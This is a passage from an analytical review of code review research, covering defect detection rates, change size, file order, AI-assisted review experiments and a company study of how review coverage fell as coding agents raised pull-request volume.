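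Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of PSP data, covering 371 and 246 programs. Using statistical models to adjust for other influences, such as programmer ability, they found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, design reviews found nearly two-thirds of the defects and code reviews found more than half. A later study of PSP course data, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), reports that design reviews found 53% of the defects programmers introduced while designing.

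This is the strongest support in the industrial records for reading slowly. The recommended rate is less than half of SmartBear's upper limit, and even careful reviewers missed close to half of the defects in the code, compared with the 10–30% that SmartBear's claim implies. The true share they missed must be higher, because testing doesn't find every defect.

The results apply only loosely to reviewing a colleague's pull request, and even less to reviewing an agent's. PSP reviewers read their own small programs, whose purpose they understood completely. They also reviewed before compiling, so a compiler would have caught some of the mistakes they found. Reading speeds were not randomly assigned, so programmers might have slowed down on programs where they suspected mistakes.

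Paulk's earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), drew on similar data from classes and industrial team projects. It found that program size, programmer ability and disciplined working methods affected quality, but years of experience and choice of programming language did not. It also found that teams could hold reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate. Reviews may therefore have been too quick to be of much use even when records show that every change was reviewed.

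### From reviews to failures after release

Other researchers have compared review records with the bugs reported after release, instead of counting the defects that reviewers found. For each component of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, they measured review coverage (the proportion of changes that someone had reviewed) and participation (how involved the reviewers were). Using statistical models, they estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional post-release defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

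The participation result is more relevant here because it suggests that a project can review nearly everything and still let more defects through if reviewers approve changes without discussing them. This gives some reason to worry about silent approvals, but the findings are correlations. Reviewers may say little about a component because nobody left on the project understands it, which would also cause bugs. The "up to" figures are also the largest estimates, and most components would have fared better.

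Bavota and Russo (2015) found that unreviewed changes were about twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones, although projects presumably don't choose at random which changes skip review. *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, by Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, reports a root-cause analysis at their organisation that attributed 66% of the defects examined to weaknesses in review, including missing or incomplete reviews and unprepared reviewers. Those defects took up 73% of the effort spent on fixing bugs.

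Hindsight inflates a figure like 66%, because once engineers know where a bug is, they can easily say that a good reviewer would have seen it. The analysis also looked only at defects that had escaped, so it doesn't measure how many others the same reviewers caught. It does list failures unrelated to the limits of attention, such as changes that nobody read, whose length hardly mattered.

### Change size in ordinary review

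Before coding agents, most changes reviewed at Google were so small that SmartBear's limits mattered little. Sadowski and colleagues found that more than 35% of changes there modified a single file and about 10% modified a single line. The median change was 24 lines, which a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would finish in about seven minutes. Google's records show that small, quick reviews are workable for a company with thousands of engineers. They include too few large changes to show how reviewers are affected by facing them every day, as reviewers of agent-written code now do at some companies.

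*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found no relationship between a PR's size and its time to merge, and no particular type of change that merged faster than the others. It analyzed 826,259 merged PRs from GitHub, taken from ten popular projects with many merged PRs for each programming language. It excluded PRs with a merge time of zero, to leave those that had probably received a real review. Time to merge is a poor measure of reading speed because most of it is waiting. If a PR waits a day for a reviewer, it makes little difference to the total whether she then reads it for five minutes or an hour. The result is therefore consistent both with reviewers skimming large changes and with reviewers reading them carefully after a long wait.

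An online textbook chapter on modern code review states that in 212,687 PRs from 82 open-source projects, 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in PRs of 200 to 400 lines, and that defect discovery drops sharply beyond that size. It attributes the figures to *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), a paper about using large language models to match code reviews to developers' competencies. Judging by its title, the paper was not mainly about how size affects human reviewers. The figures are second-hand, and they are also odd. If changes in these projects were nearly as small as Google's, most PRs would be under 200 lines, and it would be surprising to find so many of the defects in PRs of 200 to 400 lines.

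Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that reviewers are most effective on PRs of 200 to 400 lines. If reviewers found exactly half of the defects in every PR, whatever its size, and 70% of all defects were in PRs of that length, then 70% of the detected defects would be there too. Very large PRs would account for few detected defects if there were few of them. Measuring effectiveness requires the total number of defects in each size band, which is also missing from the Cisco data. The claim shouldn't count as independent support for the 400-line rule.

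### The dispute over the 15%

The Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of review comments indicated a possible defect, let alone one that should block the change. Greiler said much the same in a *Communications of the ACM* conversation among members of Microsoft's review-tool team. Bacchelli and Bird had also found that few comments at Microsoft were about defects.

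Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, correctly objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. As an analogy, it notes that only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, but smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers. If 100 reviews produce 400 comments, and 60 of those each identify a different real defect, then 15% of the comments are about defects. The reviewers found 75% of the defects if the changes contained 80, but 10% if they contained 600.

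The share also changes for reasons unrelated to bugs. If the team in this example installed an automatic code formatter and 200 comments about layout disappeared, the share would double to 30% without anyone finding another defect. Nor does the share of comments measure the share of time spent on bugs. A remark about a variable name takes seconds to write, while a comment about a bug may follow an hour of reading, and an hour of reading may also produce no comment. Some writers still treat the two shares as the same, as the textbook chapter does when it discusses what engineers are doing in the 75% to 85% of reviewing time that isn't about bugs.

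The reply is also wrong to argue that if reviews averaged four comments, more than half would include one about a defect. If 15% of comments are about defects, four comments give an average of 0.6 defect comments per review, but some reviews would have several and others none. If each review had exactly four comments and defect comments were scattered randomly, about 48% of reviews would have at least one. The proportion would be lower if defect comments cluster in bad changes, as they probably do. As evidence that review works, the reply also cites a rate of one defect every ten minutes from *Making Software*. Cohen, who sold review tools, wrote a chapter in that book, so part of the answer to Microsoft relies on his work.

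Nothing in the reply contradicts the Microsoft paper's narrower claim that reviews often don't find functional defects serious enough to block a change. Whether this is a failure of review depends on how many such defects there were. Most changes might have none, particularly if their authors tested them first.

The paper's figures on familiarity with the code are more useful. When reviewers had never seen a part of the codebase, code authors judged only 33% of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the share was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. The share of useful comments is not a defect detection rate, and the reviewers who returned to the same code may have been better to begin with. But a doubling by the third review is a large effect, and limits on lines, minutes or speed don't account for familiarity.

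## Experiments in which reviewers look for known defects

Experimenters who plant defects can measure how much worse reviewers do on a large change than on a small one, which the industrial records can't show. They can also assign reviewers to code at random, so that risky code doesn't all go to the most careful people. An early experiment in industry used random assignment but planted no defects.

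### Inspections on a live project

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, on a project to write a compiler for the developers of a telephone switching system. For each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, they randomly chose the number of review teams (one or two) and the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four). With two teams, they also chose whether the author had to fix the first team's findings before the second team began. They picked the reviewers at random from 11 experienced developers. Each reviewer read the code alone, usually for no more than two hours, and the team then met to agree on a list of defects.

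Two reviewers found as many defects per line as four, and a single reviewer found fewer. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two made no difference. Having the author fix defects between the two sessions didn't reliably help, and for teams of two it raised the median wait from 10 working days to 20, so the researchers dropped it.

Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so Porter and colleagues compared defect densities, as SmartBear's analysts later did at Cisco. Random assignment makes the comparison much safer, because a difficult module was as likely to go to one reviewer as to four. If one group reported fewer defects per line, the difference came from the reviewing or from chance. But we can't tell from the figures whether two reviewers found 30% of the defects or 80%. Chance is also a real possibility, because the poor result for single reviewers rests on seven inspections.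 The researchers stopped using single reviewers once the results looked bad enough to put the product at risk. The result still deserves attention because the median change at Google had one reviewer.

The researchers considered estimating the total number of defects from how many the reviewers found in common. If one reviewer finds six defects and another finds five, and three are the same, the second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If she also found half of all the defects, there were about ten. The method failed at Lucent because reviewers of the same code often found entirely different defects, and with no overlap the estimate has no upper limit. The lack of overlap could mean that reviewers missed most defects, but inspections also found few defects that could overlap. The median was 12 per thousand lines, or three or four in a typical 300-line unit.

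Individual reviewers at Lucent did equally well in teams of two and four, but the larger teams discarded more of their members' findings when they met. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those findings were real defects. Modern code review has no such meeting, so a third or fourth reviewer who finds different defects might add more than one did at Lucent.

Only 13% of the issues that Lucent reviewers noted while reading alone were defects that would affect how the program worked. That is close to the share of comments about possible defects that Microsoft reported 18 years later, even though the Lucent reviewers were told to look for defects and had hours to do it.

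### Planting the defects

To measure the detection rate, researchers insert defects into realistic code and ask people to review it. They read every remark and count a defect as found if a remark points to the right place and describes the problem. In a typical defect from *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), the documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 paid full price.

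In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether the order of files matters and compared small changes with larger ones. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave some reviewers a list of comments from an AI model.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Code | Time | Known defects found | Main weakness |
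|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | Pool of 11 developers | About 300 lines per inspection | Usually two hours at most | Unknown | Nobody knew the total number of defects |
| Baum and colleagues | 50, of whom 46 were professionals | Changes of 31, 233 and 490 lines | No limit | 59% in the small change, 35% in the larger ones | The small change always came first |
| Fregnan and colleagues | 106, of whom 72 were developers | Five files of 44–63 lines | Not fixed | 49% found one defect, 47% the other | Only two defects |
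| Tufano and colleagues | 29 developers | Programs of 75–528 lines | Not fixed | Median of 50% without AI help | Only 24 reviews for each condition |

Unaided reviewers found roughly half of the defects in several of these settings, much as PSP programmers did in their own code. The similarity is partly due to how the experiments were designed. A defect that everyone or no one finds can't reveal a difference between two groups, so experimenters try to avoid such defects. Tufano and colleagues left out bugs that would crash the program, and Fregnan and colleagues tried out their defects on 15 people first. A 50% detection rate in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of the rate for all bugs in ordinary code.

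Other features of these experiments raise or lower the detection rate. The reviewers don't know the code, so they should find fewer defects than colleagues who work on it every day. But the code contains many more defects than they usually see, which probably makes them search harder, as in the luggage-screening experiments. One of Baum's participants said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad".

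The planted defects also have to be visible in the code that participants receive, which rules out changes that look correct but solve the wrong problem or break an assumption in a distant part of the system. Tufano's team based its issues on a catalogue of problems that reviewers had found in real reviews. That made the mix realistic, but such a catalogue is unlikely to include types of defect that reviewers habitually overlook.

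### Small changes and larger ones

Baum and colleagues asked each participant to review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. Participants reviewed a 31-line change as a warm-up, then two larger changes in random order. They knew they were looking for errors in the program's behaviour and had no time limit.

| | Small change | Change B | Change A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
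| Defects present | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Average defects found | 1.76 | 3.5 | 3.16 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Defects found per kLOC | 57 | 15 | 6 |
| Average time | 8.5 minutes | 27 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Lines read per hour | About 220 | About 520 | About 1,230 |

The last four rows show why a density curve like Cisco's is a poor guide to what reviewers miss. Between the 31-line change and the 490-line one, the density of defects found fell by almost 90%, but the detection rate fell by only about 40%. Density fell mostly because the larger change had fewer defects per line to find, with 18 per thousand lines compared with about 97 in the smaller one.

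Reviewers did no worse on the 490-line change than on the 233-line one. Much of the longer change was moved code, while the shorter one had more complex logic. Line count was therefore a poor measure of how difficult a change was to review, as McLoughlin argued about the Cisco data.

Detection rates depend on which defects a change contains, so the researchers also compared detection of a single kind of defect, a call that passes two arguments in the wrong order. To notice it, a reviewer has to compare the call with the method's definition elsewhere in the change. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found the swapped arguments. The 490-line change contained two such swaps. Of the 25 participants who saw it as their first large change, 9 found one swap and 8 found the other. Depending on the swap, 10 or 11 of these 25 found the one in the small change but missed the one in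 the large change, and none did the reverse. This is good evidence that the same kind of mistake is harder to find in a larger change.

The experiment by Baum and colleagues is weaker evidence about why reviewers miss more defects in larger changes. The participants read the 490-line change almost six times as fast as the small one, so they may have missed more because they gave each line less time. Baum and colleagues say they can't tell whether the larger changes overloaded people or whether people decided to put in less effort. Their other results point towards time, since the time a participant spent reviewing had the strongest association with the number of defects found of any factor they measured.

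Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, mattered less. The researchers measured it in 45 of the participants with a test that involved remembering letters while doing arithmetic. Scores had almost no correlation with the total number of defects found (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and a modest one (0.24) with the number of delocalised defects found. Delocalised defects, such as the swapped arguments, require combining information from different parts of the code. Review time had correlations of 0.35 with the total and 0.44 with delocalised defects. Working memory also didn't clearly explain the drop between small and large changes, since the drop wasn't significantly larger for people with low scores.

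Fatigue doesn't explain much of it. Participants found an average of 3.68 defects in 30 minutes in their first large review and 2.98 in 21 minutes in their second, so their rate rose from about seven defects an hour to almost nine. They were just as good at spotting the swapped arguments in the second review. Tired reviewers in this experiment seem to have stopped sooner rather than become less observant, but they had been reviewing for only about an hour, so attention could still decline over an afternoon.

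Dropout probably also makes large changes look easier to review in this experiment than they are. Of the 92 people who submitted the warm-up review, 24 gave up during the first large review and 13 during the second. The 50 who finished were presumably more patient than those who quit. At work, a reviewer who loses patience with a PR can approve it instead of dropping out.

### Splitting a change

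None of these experiments varied the size of a change while keeping its defects the same. Baum's came closest because it put swapped arguments in changes of different sizes, but the swaps were in different code and reviewers always saw the small change first. A cleaner test would put the same call with swapped arguments into a 30-line change and a 500-line version of that change, then randomly assign each reviewer one of the two.

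*The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports an experiment in which 28 developers reviewed the same work either as one mixed change or split into separate changes. Splitting led to fewer false reports, but reviewers found no more defects. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Tao and Kim's earlier study of 18 students, which Baum and colleagues cite, found that separating unrelated changes can help people understand them.

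Splitting a PR may also have a drawback. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers who first read through all the code, before studying any line closely, found the defect sooner. Reading through all the code is easy with a small program, and easier with a small PR than a large one. But if a developer spreads a single feature over ten PRs and sends them to different people, nobody reads through the whole feature.

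These findings give some support to keeping PRs small, because reviewers read small changes more slowly and find a larger share of the defects in them. But they don't show that splitting a 1,000-line PR into five pieces will raise the detection rate if reviewers spend the same total time on it.

### The last file in the list

Review tools such as GitHub's list the files in a PR alphabetically, so a file's name determines whether reviewers see it first or last. Bacchelli (2022), summarising earlier research in a set of slides, reports that reviewers started with the top file in more than half of reviews, and that in almost 40% of moves between files they went to the next file in the list.

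Fregnan and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking people to review a change of five files. The change contained two defects, the discount error and a missing `break` statement in the code that calculated shipping costs. The missing `break` made the program apply a second multiplier to UK orders. One group of reviewers got the discount error in the first file and the shipping error in the last, and the other group got the reverse. The researchers did not tell the reviewers that the change contained defects.

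| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping error | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper reports that reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the discount error when it was in the last file. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't, so they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. The chance of finding it fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about 40%. For the shipping error, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. The experiment tested only two defects and found a clear effect for one, so it can't show how large the effect is for defects in general.

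Reviewers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which supports the idea that their attention declined. Over 70% thought the defect's position had made no difference to whether they found it.

The pattern also appears in ordinary work. In PRs from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, Fregnan and colleagues found that files later in the list received fewer comments, even after adjusting for lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. The experiment makes inattention a more likely explanation than later files being better. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that such studies don't establish whether a file's position is linked to how many bug fixes it later needs. It examines that link and concludes that file order is an important and neglected factor in review quality.

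The order of code within a change may matter too. Baum and colleagues compared orders that kept related code together with orders that scattered it. Just over half of the participants thought the change in the scattered order was more complicated. Results were slightly better when related code was kept together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had 50 participants, and the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60.

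An author or a tool could apply these results by putting the riskiest file first. This shifts reviewers' attention without adding to it, so the files moved to the bottom will probably get a worse review. Reordering makes sense if someone can tell which files are risky. The effect of file order could be much stronger in a PR with 50 files than in one with five, but no reviewer in these experiments read 50.

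### Checklists, tools and security defects

Another way to direct attention is to tell reviewers what to look for. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared 70 participants who reviewed in their own way, with a checklist, or with a checklist that also guided them through the code step by step. The researchers found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance, although the guided checklist helped more with a simple review and the plain checklist helped more with a complex one. The magazine Horizons reported that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Most participants had little or no experience of code review, and a checklist probably helps a beginner more than someone who already checks those things habitually.

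Tufano and colleagues summarise experiments on other kinds of help. In one, 183 undergraduates each reviewed five programs, and turning review into a game didn't change the quality of their reviews. In another, a tool that showed which other parts of a program a change affected let reviewers find more bugs and work faster, but only 11 people took part. The improvement makes sense because the tool supplies information that reviewers would otherwise have to work out themselves.

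Vulnerabilities are a harder test because a vulnerable program usually works correctly until somebody attacks it. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the differences between reviewers may partly reflect how readily they reported a suspected problem.

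Braz and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people a code change that failed to check its input properly, a common and well-known type of vulnerability. Many reviewers who missed it at first found it after being warned that the code was vulnerable, but 60 of the 146 still couldn't, presumably because they lacked knowledge rather than attention. In a later experiment with 150 participants, the same group found that asking reviewers to focus on security raised the chance of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the change.

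These results suggest that reviewers miss vulnerabilities in large part because they aren't looking for them. Telling reviewers to look takes almost no effort, so it seems worth trying for changes to sensitive code. The effect would probably shrink with repetition, because a reviewer who reads the same reminder on every PR will stop noticing it. An experiment in which each person does one review can't measure that decline.

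### Reviewing with an AI model's comments

Tufano and colleagues tested how starting with an AI model's list of suspected problems affects a reviewer's own search. They planted 48 issues in twelve small programs, six in Java and six in Python. About 70% were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and the rest were functional errors. The 29 participants had all worked as professional developers and had 11 years of programming experience on average.

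Each participant received up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition, they had no review to start from. In another, they started with a review that GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had written in response to a one-sentence request. In the third, they started with a review that listed all the planted issues. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but told participants that it was automatically generated. It represented a much better tool than any available at the time.

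| Median result | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of all kinds reported | 7.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Time taken | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With GPT-4's help, reviewers reported more problems, but the additional ones were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the extra issues that people found by themselves, and 1.6 for the extra issues from GPT-4. The two developers agreed only moderately, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 may not be real. GPT-4 missed some obvious errors, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

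GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average. Reviewers who were given those comments reported 50% in total, the same share as people working alone, so they added very little to GPT-4's list. If they had found half of the remaining 58%, the total would have been 71%. Part of this gap is expected, because the issues GPT-4 missed were probably the difficult ones. But the reviewers also did less searching themselves. People working alone reported 7.7 issues each on average, while those with GPT-4's review reported 11.8, of which 7.1 came from GPT-4 and 4.7 were their own. Their comments also clustered on lines that GPT-4 had already pointed out.

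This matters most when the list is wrong or empty. GPT-4 found no issues in the Python version of a stopwatch program, which contained four planted ones. It listed 14 issues for a Java maze generator that contained one.

The median review took longer with either kind of list than without one, although the differences weren't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Reading and checking comments takes time even when they are all correct. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews didn't change significantly either. The researchers acknowledge that the study, with 24 reviews in each condition, may have been too small to detect real effects.

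An earlier experiment suggests that comments don't always narrow a reviewer's search. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 people to review code and showed some of them an existing comment about a bug. The comment didn't stop them from finding other kinds of bugs, and it reminded them to look for a type that reviewers usually overlook. People may have added so little to the list of nine comments because it looked like a finished review, whereas a single comment clearly leaves most of the code unexamined.

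GPT-4 is old by the standards of 2026, when the best review agent that Yang and colleagues tested caught 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects with its top five comments. Results with the complete list are probably a better guide to such a tool than results with GPT-4. Participants kept practically every comment on that list, and so found nearly all of the planted issues. If a tool finds 70% of the bugs and the reviewer adds nothing, that is still better than the 50% that people found alone. Finding the remaining 30% would depend on a reviewer who has learned that the tool is usually right. The results don't show how well such a reviewer would do, because the complete list missed none of the planted issues.

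Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the automated comments. This should keep the two searches independent, though it saves no time. Developers may not like this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI review tool on real work. One presented its review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the version that presented its review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study did not measure how many defects they found.

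### Changes the size that agents produce

The largest piece of code reviewed in the experiments by Porter, Baum, Fregnan and Tufano was a program of 528 lines. That is longer than most ordinary changes, since the median change in the set that Yang and colleagues compiled had 189 lines, but much shorter than the PRs of several thousand lines that coding agents can produce in an afternoon. None of the four experiments set out to test how people review code written by an agent.

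We also can't extrapolate the existing results to a 5,000-line PR with much confidence. Baum's participants did much worse at 233 lines than at 31, but no worse at 490 than at 233. Extending the first drop in a straight line would predict a detection rate of zero well before 1,000 lines, while extending the flat part would predict 35% at any larger size. The actual rate for a 5,000-line PR presumably depends on how much time the reviewer spends on it. Reading it would take 23 hours at the participants' pace on the 31-line change, or four hours at their pace on the 490-line change.

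Experimenters have practical reasons for using small changes. Fregnan and colleagues expected file order to have a stronger effect in a larger change, but used only five files because they thought more people would abandon a longer review. Baum's dropout figures suggest that they were right. Volunteers who give up after half an hour are unlikely to read 5,000 lines in return for a charity donation or a chance to win 200 euros.

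An AI label might also change how people read. In Tufano's experiment, reviewers given the complete list accepted correct comments that they believed came from a machine. But no group saw the same comments under a human name, so the experiment can't show whether the label made any difference. A simple test for code would give two groups the same change and tell only one group that an agent wrote it.

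A company could run the larger experiment on its own staff. In an experiment by Porter's team, developers accepted random assignment on a real product for 18 months, on the condition that the researchers would stop any arrangement that put the project at risk. If it planted defects, the company would also need a reliable way to remove them before the merge, because these figures suggest its reviewers would miss about half.

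## Company and public-repository records since coding agents arrived

Records from teams that use coding agents show how much code reached reviewers, how much of it a person looked at and how often reviewers commented, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The most detailed records come from a company that He and colleagues followed from January 2024 to April 2026, the same company used in the earlier calculation of escaped defects.

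### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company sells an online customer support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged PRs per engineer per month. The engineers used Cursor, an AI code editor, and later Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

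A study by He and colleagues covered 196,212 PRs by 802 developers, excluding those opened by bots. The average active developer submitted 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Total volume rose 3.1-fold because the number of active developers also grew by about half.

The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the number of PRs per reviewer about doubled. Hiring didn't relieve the reviewers, because the new engineers submitted PRs too. When engineers review one another's work and each writes twice as much code, each also has twice as much to review, unless some of it skips review.

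### Separating AI from everything else that changed

A simple before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the increase, because the company was also hiring, starting new projects and pressing everyone to submit more PRs. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't can't show it either, because early users already submitted far more PRs than their colleagues before they had the tools.

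He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which combines the two comparisons. Suppose a developer submits 20 PRs a month before she starts using AI and 26 afterwards, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, her colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. Whatever raised her colleagues' output presumably raised hers too, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 divided by 1.1, which is about 1.18, or a rise of 18%. The design is staggered because people started using AI in different months. The researchers aligned developers by starting month instead of by the date of the announcement.

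The estimate is right only if a developer's output would have followed the same trend as her colleagues' had she not started using AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that some decided to work differently in the same month they picked up the tool. The comparison group also included some AI use. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, 36 had submitted at least one PR that the company labelled as AI-authored, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it was.

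Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026, well below the doubling in the raw data. Their other methods gave average effects of adoption from 14% to 42%, and one of the smaller estimates was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI probably raised the number of pull requests, but it's unclear by how much.

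This design covers what developers submitted. The company-wide review figures are trends with no comparison group, so hiring, the target and the company's choices about review may all have contributed to them.

### Larger changes, and more of them

The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller PRs. The share of PRs with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, and the share with 500 lines or more rose from 10% to 14%.

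A median of 61 lines is still small, far below SmartBear's limit of 200 to 400 lines and closer to the 31-line change in the experiment by Baum and colleagues than to that experiment's larger changes. The typical PR at this company was therefore short enough to read carefully. The difficulty was the number of PRs and the growing minority of very large ones. If 14% of PRs had at least 500 lines, and there were 3.1 times as many PRs, the company produced about four times as many of these large changes as before.

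Changed lines grew faster than PRs. The average per developer rose from 5,246 lines a month to 12,505, and the average per PR rose from about 247 lines to 288. The average PR is much larger than the median because a few are huge. With 3.1 times as many PRs, total lines grew about 3.6 times, or 2.4 times per reviewer. If these developers had been spending three hours a week on review, as Google's did, they would have needed more than seven hours to read everything at the same pace.

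### What people stopped reading

At the company studied by He and colleagues, human review coverage fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to 84% of PRs. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of PRs to 21%, and silent approvals stayed near 50%.

These percentages don't show how much the absolute numbers grew, so the table applies them to a company that goes from 1,000 to 3,100 PRs a month.

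| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All PRs | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| PRs on which a reviewer commented | 390 | About 650 |
| PRs with only silent approval | 500 | About 1,500 |
| PRs that no other person reviewed | 110 | About 990 |

The number of commented reviews rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so commented reviews per person barely changed. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The rest of the growth was in PRs that no colleague looked at, which rose about ninefold.

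We would expect this if each person had a fixed amount of attention for close review. But the bots, which produced about half of all comments at the company, may also have made some of the comments that people would otherwise have written. A reviewer who sees that a bot has already reported a missing error check may read the corrected change carefully and approve it without commenting. Tufano's experiment suggests that reviewers may instead read less carefully, since those who started with a tool's list of problems searched less on their own. Comment logs cannot be used to tell these two cases apart.

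Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-authored changes lighter review than other changes. The researchers compared PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, AI-authored PRs were as likely as others to get a human review, and received about 9% more human comments. Substantive review therefore declined over time for both kinds of PR. This comparison is less informative for the last few months, when nearly 90% of PRs carried the AI label and the few without it may have been unusual.

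Coverage also fell partly because, late in the period, the company began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic approval. Whether this was reckless depends on which PRs it chose. Letting a bot approve a corrected spelling mistake carries little risk, but letting it approve a change to the login system could do serious harm. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which PRs may skip human review, and to track the code that nobody reads.

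### Longer waits, then a way round them

The bypass followed a long period of delays. The 90th-percentile time from a PR's first commit to its merge rose in 2025, peaked near 66 hours, and fell in early 2026.

PRs with a substantive human review didn't recover in the same way. The cutoff for these PRs was about 63 hours before the volume rose, peaked near 114 hours, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, who were no faster than before. This matches the trade-off in the queueing models, since the company first waited longer for reviews and then checked less.

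The 73 hours may overstate how slow the queue remained. If the company sent its easy PRs to the bots, reviewers were left with harder ones, which would take longer even with no queue.

AI-authored PRs also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The delay doesn't necessarily mean the code was worse. The researchers suggest that reviewers were engaging with these PRs more closely. Another possibility is that authors running several agents take longer to answer comments because they have other work to check.

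### What flat reverts can rule out

A third of the company's PRs went without human review, but the rough indicators of quality barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of PRs that were reverts fell slightly.

The revert figures count how many PRs were themselves reverts, but don't link each revert to the change it undid. They therefore can't show how often AI-authored code failed, or whether engineers undid AI-authored changes more often than others. AI-authored PRs were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this may only mean that people rarely ask an agent to undo something.

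He and colleagues also checked whether people who had a PR merged opened a bug-fix PR in the same repository within the next week. They were 5.3 percentage points more likely to do so after an AI-authored PR than after other PRs. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. After allowing for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

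The test is sensible but imprecise. About 45% of PRs were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author, related or not. Judging by the published p-value, the margin of error is about two points either way. In the earlier calculation, escaped defects rose from 5.6 to 6.6 per hundred changes. Even if authors had promptly fixed every one of those additional defects, the test would probably have missed the increase.

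The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer at the company submitted 2.6 times as many bug-fix PRs, compared with 1.8 times as many PRs of all kinds. Part of the rise in bug fixes could be an artefact, because the researchers sorted PRs largely by title and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. But among PRs with titles clear enough to sort, the AI-authored ones were 8 percentage points more likely to be fixes. Developers may have been using agents to clear a backlog of old bugs, but they may also have been fixing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

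A sudden collapse in quality seems unlikely because the share of changes reverted stayed level. If changes had started to fail at several times the old rate, that share would have risen unless engineers had also become much less likely to revert faulty changes. But the follow-up test misses bugs fixed by a colleague, or by the author after two weeks, and the study has no records of outages.

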